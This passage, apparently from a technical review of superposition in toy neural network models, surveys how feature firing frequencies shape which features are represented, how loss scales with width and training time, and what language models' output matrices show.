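Setting the irrelevant features themselves to zero changed the outcome. The model then represented all 20 features, with no interference within either group. This change prevents features from different groups from firing together, but it also makes each feature fire half as often, so the experiment does not show how much each effect contributed. It does confirm that changing when features fire can alter the best arrangement in a way that the same change in importance does not.

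### The missing two-class experiment

A literature search found no experiment with exactly two sparsity classes, which is the version of problem 4.4 that Nanda suggested. The closest match is in an appendix to the paper by Ivanov and colleagues, who trained a model with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and nine sparsity classes, from 0.1 to 0.9. Even the rarest features fire on a tenth of inputs, so the experiment does not test a mixture of common and very rare features.

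## What large models with power-law frequencies show

Researchers can't compare arrangements one by one when a model has thousands of features, so they measure averages, such as how many features the model represents and how its loss depends on its width m, the number of dimensions. They usually set the features' firing probabilities with a power law, p_i ∝ 1/i^a, where i is the feature's rank by frequency, because word frequencies roughly follow such a law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reports measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 for the tokens in two collections of English text.

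The frequency exponent a sets how unequally often the features fire. Among 10,000 features, the most common fires about 6 times as often as the rarest at a = 0.2, 100 times as often at a = 0.5 and 10,000 times as often at a = 1.

### Two ways for the loss to fall with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained ReLU output models on equally important features with unequal frequencies. Most models had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and the largest had 10,240 features and 1,024 dimensions. Active features took values between 0 and 2, and most experiments averaged one active feature per input.

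To vary superposition without changing the data, they altered weight decay, a common training step that shrinks the weights a little at each update. Positive weight decay shortened every feature direction, and at suitable strengths the models kept roughly m features and dropped the rest. For a negative setting γ, they used a different update:

W_i ← W_i + η|γ|(1/‖W_i‖ − 1)W_i

Here η is the learning rate. The update lengthens directions shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones, so it pushes the model to represent every feature. Liu and colleagues call the two outcomes weak and strong superposition.

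Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss came from dropped features. If a model reconstructs the r most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the others, its loss is

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>r} p_i

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. The loss is thus proportional to the summed frequency of the features that the model has not learned. If r is about m, a is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, this sum falls as m^−(a−1). At a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. When the frequencies followed an exponential or a straight line instead of a power law, the loss did not follow a power law either.

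Under strong superposition, the loss fell as about 1/m for all three frequency curves, so doubling the width m roughly halved it. In the largest models, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 for a power law with a = 1.2 and 0.89 for linear frequencies. Liu and colleagues explain this geometrically. When many more than m unit vectors share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least about 1/m. The loss depends on these squared overlaps, so it falls at the same rate.

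When frequencies were very unequal (a above about 1.5), the loss fell faster than 1/m, roughly as m^(−2(a−1)). Liu and colleagues suggest that about m²/2 of the most frequent features can keep their overlaps small, while the rarer ones overlap more. Consistent with this, the total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2 also falls as m^(−2(a−1)).

This explanation is incomplete. If the loss were the sum of a frequent part and a rare part, the part that falls more slowly would dominate in wide models, so the loss would follow the smaller of the two exponents. In the trained models, it followed the larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training favours the frequent features more as frequencies become more unequal, but they observed that the larger exponent applies and did not derive it. In models wide enough for every feature to keep its overlaps small, the exponent still rose above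 1 at high a, though by less. They concluded that the division into two groups was too simple and that overlap probably changes gradually with frequency.

### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, so the loss alone determined which features a model represented. Their main experiments had 10,000 equally important features, with values between 0 and 2 as before.

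The first experiments gave all features equal frequencies, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow models represented some of these identical features with directions of substantial length and gave the rest directions of almost zero length. The number of represented features always exceeded the width m, so even these models used superposition. This number grew steadily with width, and from a width of about 350 the model represented every feature, with directions of nearly equal length. The loss fell slowly with width before this transition and as about 1/m after it, so the 1/m law doesn't require negative weight decay.

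The transition occurs because interference shrinks as a model gets wider, while the loss from dropping a feature stays the same. With E the average number of active features and n the total number, dropping a feature adds about (4/3)E/n to the loss. If the model represents all n features, interference costs each of them about

(2/3) · (E²/(nm)) · log(n/E)

These two amounts are equal at m = (E/2) log(n/E). The transition comes at twice that width, because representing one more feature also adds interference to all the others. The critical width is therefore

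m* ≈ E log(n/E)

The formula gives 265 for n = 10,000 and E = 50, somewhat below the width of about 350 at which the trained models had reached full representation. The formula is exact only in the limit where E is large but still a tiny fraction of n.

For the largest models Liu and colleagues trained, with E = 1, the same formula gives a critical width of only about 9. This estimate is rough because those models had unequal frequencies and few active features. But it suggests that the weak superposition in most of them came from weight decay rather than a shortage of dimensions.

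### The random-projection approximation

Guo and colleagues derived these results from an approximation with five steps:

1. Divide the features into r represented ones, which all have the same length and bias, and n − r dropped ones, which have no direction.
2. For each dropped feature, use the loss from outputting its average value.
3. For each represented feature, treat the interference as random noise from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its variance is the number of active represented features, times the average squared value of an active feature, times the average squared overlap between directions. For the overlap, use the smallest possible value, (r − m)/(m(r − 1)).
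4. Find the length and bias that minimise the expected loss of the represented features, averaging over how many of them are active.
5. Find the value of r that minimises the total loss. If it is n, the model represents everything.

When r is much larger than m, the overlap in step 3 is close to 1/m, as it is for randomly chosen directions. The approximation gets its name from this similarity.

With equal frequencies, the approximation closely matches both the number of represented features and the loss. It slightly overestimates the loss of models that represent every feature, because their interference has fewer large positive values than a Gaussian distribution would, and those are the values that pass through the ReLU. This error disappears as the width becomes a smaller fraction of the number of features.

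### What unequal frequencies change

When Guo and colleagues raised the frequency exponent and kept E fixed, the critical width increased and the loss decreased.

The critical width increased because the model represents rare features last. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss. If the model represents it, other active features interfere with its output even when it is inactive, and a more negative bias removes that interference but also weakens the feature's signal. Even so, at moderate exponents, wide enough models represented every feature, which none of Jain's five-feature models did.

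Guo and colleagues extended the approximation by assuming that the represented group is the r most frequent features. This version predicts the rise in critical width but not the fall in loss. For wide models, it predicts that the loss depends only on the average firing probability, so making frequencies unequal should have no effect.

The mistake is in step 3, which gives every represented feature the same amount of interference. In the trained models, frequent features had more space. Guo and colleagues measured this with the leverage score, which is related to capacity. Like capacity, it ranges from 0 to 1 for each feature and sums to m over all features. If a feature's score is h, its squared overlaps with all other features add up to about 1/h − 1, so a higher score means less interference. Giving frequent features more space reduces the loss because the ReLU can't remove interference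 from a feature that is active, and frequent features are active more often.

A corrected calculation lets length, bias and leverage vary slightly with frequency. It correctly predicts that frequent features get more space and that the loss falls, but it overestimates how much the features differ. It assumes that all frequencies are close to the average, but even at a = 0.2, the most frequent of 10,000 features fires about five times as often as average.

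The theory also limits how high the exponent can go, because no firing probability can exceed 1. With 10,000 features, the exponent must stay below 0.70 at E = 50 and below 0.995 at E = 10. To test higher exponents, Guo and colleagues reduced E to 1. As the exponent rose, the represented and dropped groups moved closer together. At a = 2 they had merged even in narrow models, and length changed continuously with rank. The transition was clear only up to an exponent of about 1, so the token frequencies of real text are near the edge of the range where the theory applies.

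### Whether frequent features have longer directions

Liu and colleagues found that under strong superposition, frequent features were more likely to have directions longer than 1, while rare features tended to have directions slightly shorter than 1. Guo and colleagues found the opposite trend in fully represented models, where more frequent features had shorter directions.

Both papers found that frequent features overlap less with others, so they don't disagree about how much space these features get. Guo and colleagues attribute the shorter directions of frequent features to this lower interference. When a feature has less interference, a less negative bias is enough to remove that interference, so the direction needs less extra length to restore the feature's signal.

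Negative weight decay could reverse this pattern. It pulls every direction's length toward 1 equally strongly, whereas the loss affects frequent features more because errors on them occur more often. A frequent feature's direction could therefore reach the length that the loss favors, which is above 1, while a rare feature's direction stayed close to 1. It would also lengthen the directions of rare features that the loss alone would leave very short, which could explain the lengths just below 1. In the partially represented models that Guo and colleagues trained, frequent features likewise had longer directions than rare ones, since the models had dropped most of the rare ones.

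Liu and colleagues describe two groups of lengths, separated by a gap at 1, at every exponent they tested, starting from zero. Frequency can't separate the groups at an exponent of zero, because all features are then equally frequent. Guo and colleagues found no such gap in fully represented models with equal frequencies, which suggests that the two results differ because of training.

Weight decay is therefore a plausible explanation, but neither study isolates it. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on length mainly at a = 0.2, with 10,000 features and E = 10, while Liu and colleagues used exponents up to 2, with 1,000 features and E = 1. Liu and colleagues scanned ten weight-decay settings evenly spaced from −1 to 1, which skipped zero, the only setting Guo and colleagues used.

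### How fast the loss falls during training

Frequency could also affect how quickly a model learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, using models that had to output i^−b · x_i for each of 1,024 features. The exponent a controlled how fast frequency fell with rank, and b separately controlled how fast the target's size fell. They treat b as a measure of importance.

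Their baseline was a linear model with as many dimensions as features and no superposition. It learns each feature at a rate proportional to its frequency, so after training time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features. The remaining features determine the loss, which falls as

t^−(a+2b−1)/a

Frequency affects both how soon the model learns a feature and how much that feature adds to the loss. Importance affects only how much the feature adds to the loss, because b changes the size of the target, not the weight of its errors. If b changed the weight I_i from the ReLU output model instead, it would also affect how soon the model learns the feature, and frequency and importance would be interchangeable in this linear case.

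To create superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions using fixed random directions. They trained a matrix that acted on the compressed vector, followed by a bias and a ReLU. In the middle of training, the loss fell as about 1/t for every combination of a and b they tested. Mixing the features randomly made the model learn frequent and rare ones in parallel instead of one after another.

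At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent rose from 0.09 to about 1, which Chen and colleagues describe as a more than tenfold acceleration. Training ten times longer reduces the loss by 19% with an exponent of 0.09 and by 90% with an exponent of 1. But the gain depends on importance. At b = 0.5, the baseline formula gives an exponent of exactly 1 for every a, so superposition does not improve it. The advantage is also temporary, because a compressed model eventually stops at a higher loss than a full-width one.

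The baseline had no ReLU or bias, so the comparison does not isolate superposition. Chen and colleagues report that the 1/t law appears only with the ReLU and bias, and they could not explain why the exponent is 1. When they made the directions learnable at a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent stayed between 0.99 and 1.08. In the main experiments, however, the directions were fixed and equally long, so frequent features could not gain capacity. The study therefore provides little evidence about which features a model would learn to represent.

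### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues compared their toy models with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output matrix, which has one direction per token and converts the final activation vector into a score for each. The vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the number of dimensions, m, yet every token had a direction of substantial length. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

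These results show that the output matrices are in superposition and that the loss scales much as the toy model predicts, but they don't establish that interference causes the scaling. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the wider models had more layers and parameters too. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what determines the loss in the whole network. The token frequencies had exponents close to 1 for every tokenizer and dataset, so the comparison can't test whether the 1/m law holds for other frequency distributions.

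Guo and colleagues cite later evidence as well. They list *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), by Liu and Gore, among the language-model experiments that support the 1/m law. They also point to a distillation experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. Models narrower than a critical width, which scaled as E log(n/E), could not reduce their loss below a floor.

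Enoch and Dohmatob analysed a model which shows that overlapping directions alone do not guarantee a 1/m law. The model predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random directions and a linear readout. When a > 1, their equations imply that the part of the error due to limited width falls as m^−(a−1), as under weak superposition. When a < 1, as in the text they measured, this error hardly falls until the width is a large fraction of the vocabulary. Their experiments on real text closely matched the predicted curves.

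The missing nonlinearity probably matters more than the fixed directions. Chen and colleagues also used fixed random directions, but with a ReLU, and at a = 1.1 their final loss fell as m^−1.30. A language model's output is also nonlinear, but it uses a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, instead of a ReLU.

Real features are also correlated, unlike those in the toy models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that interference between words that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can improve reconstruction.
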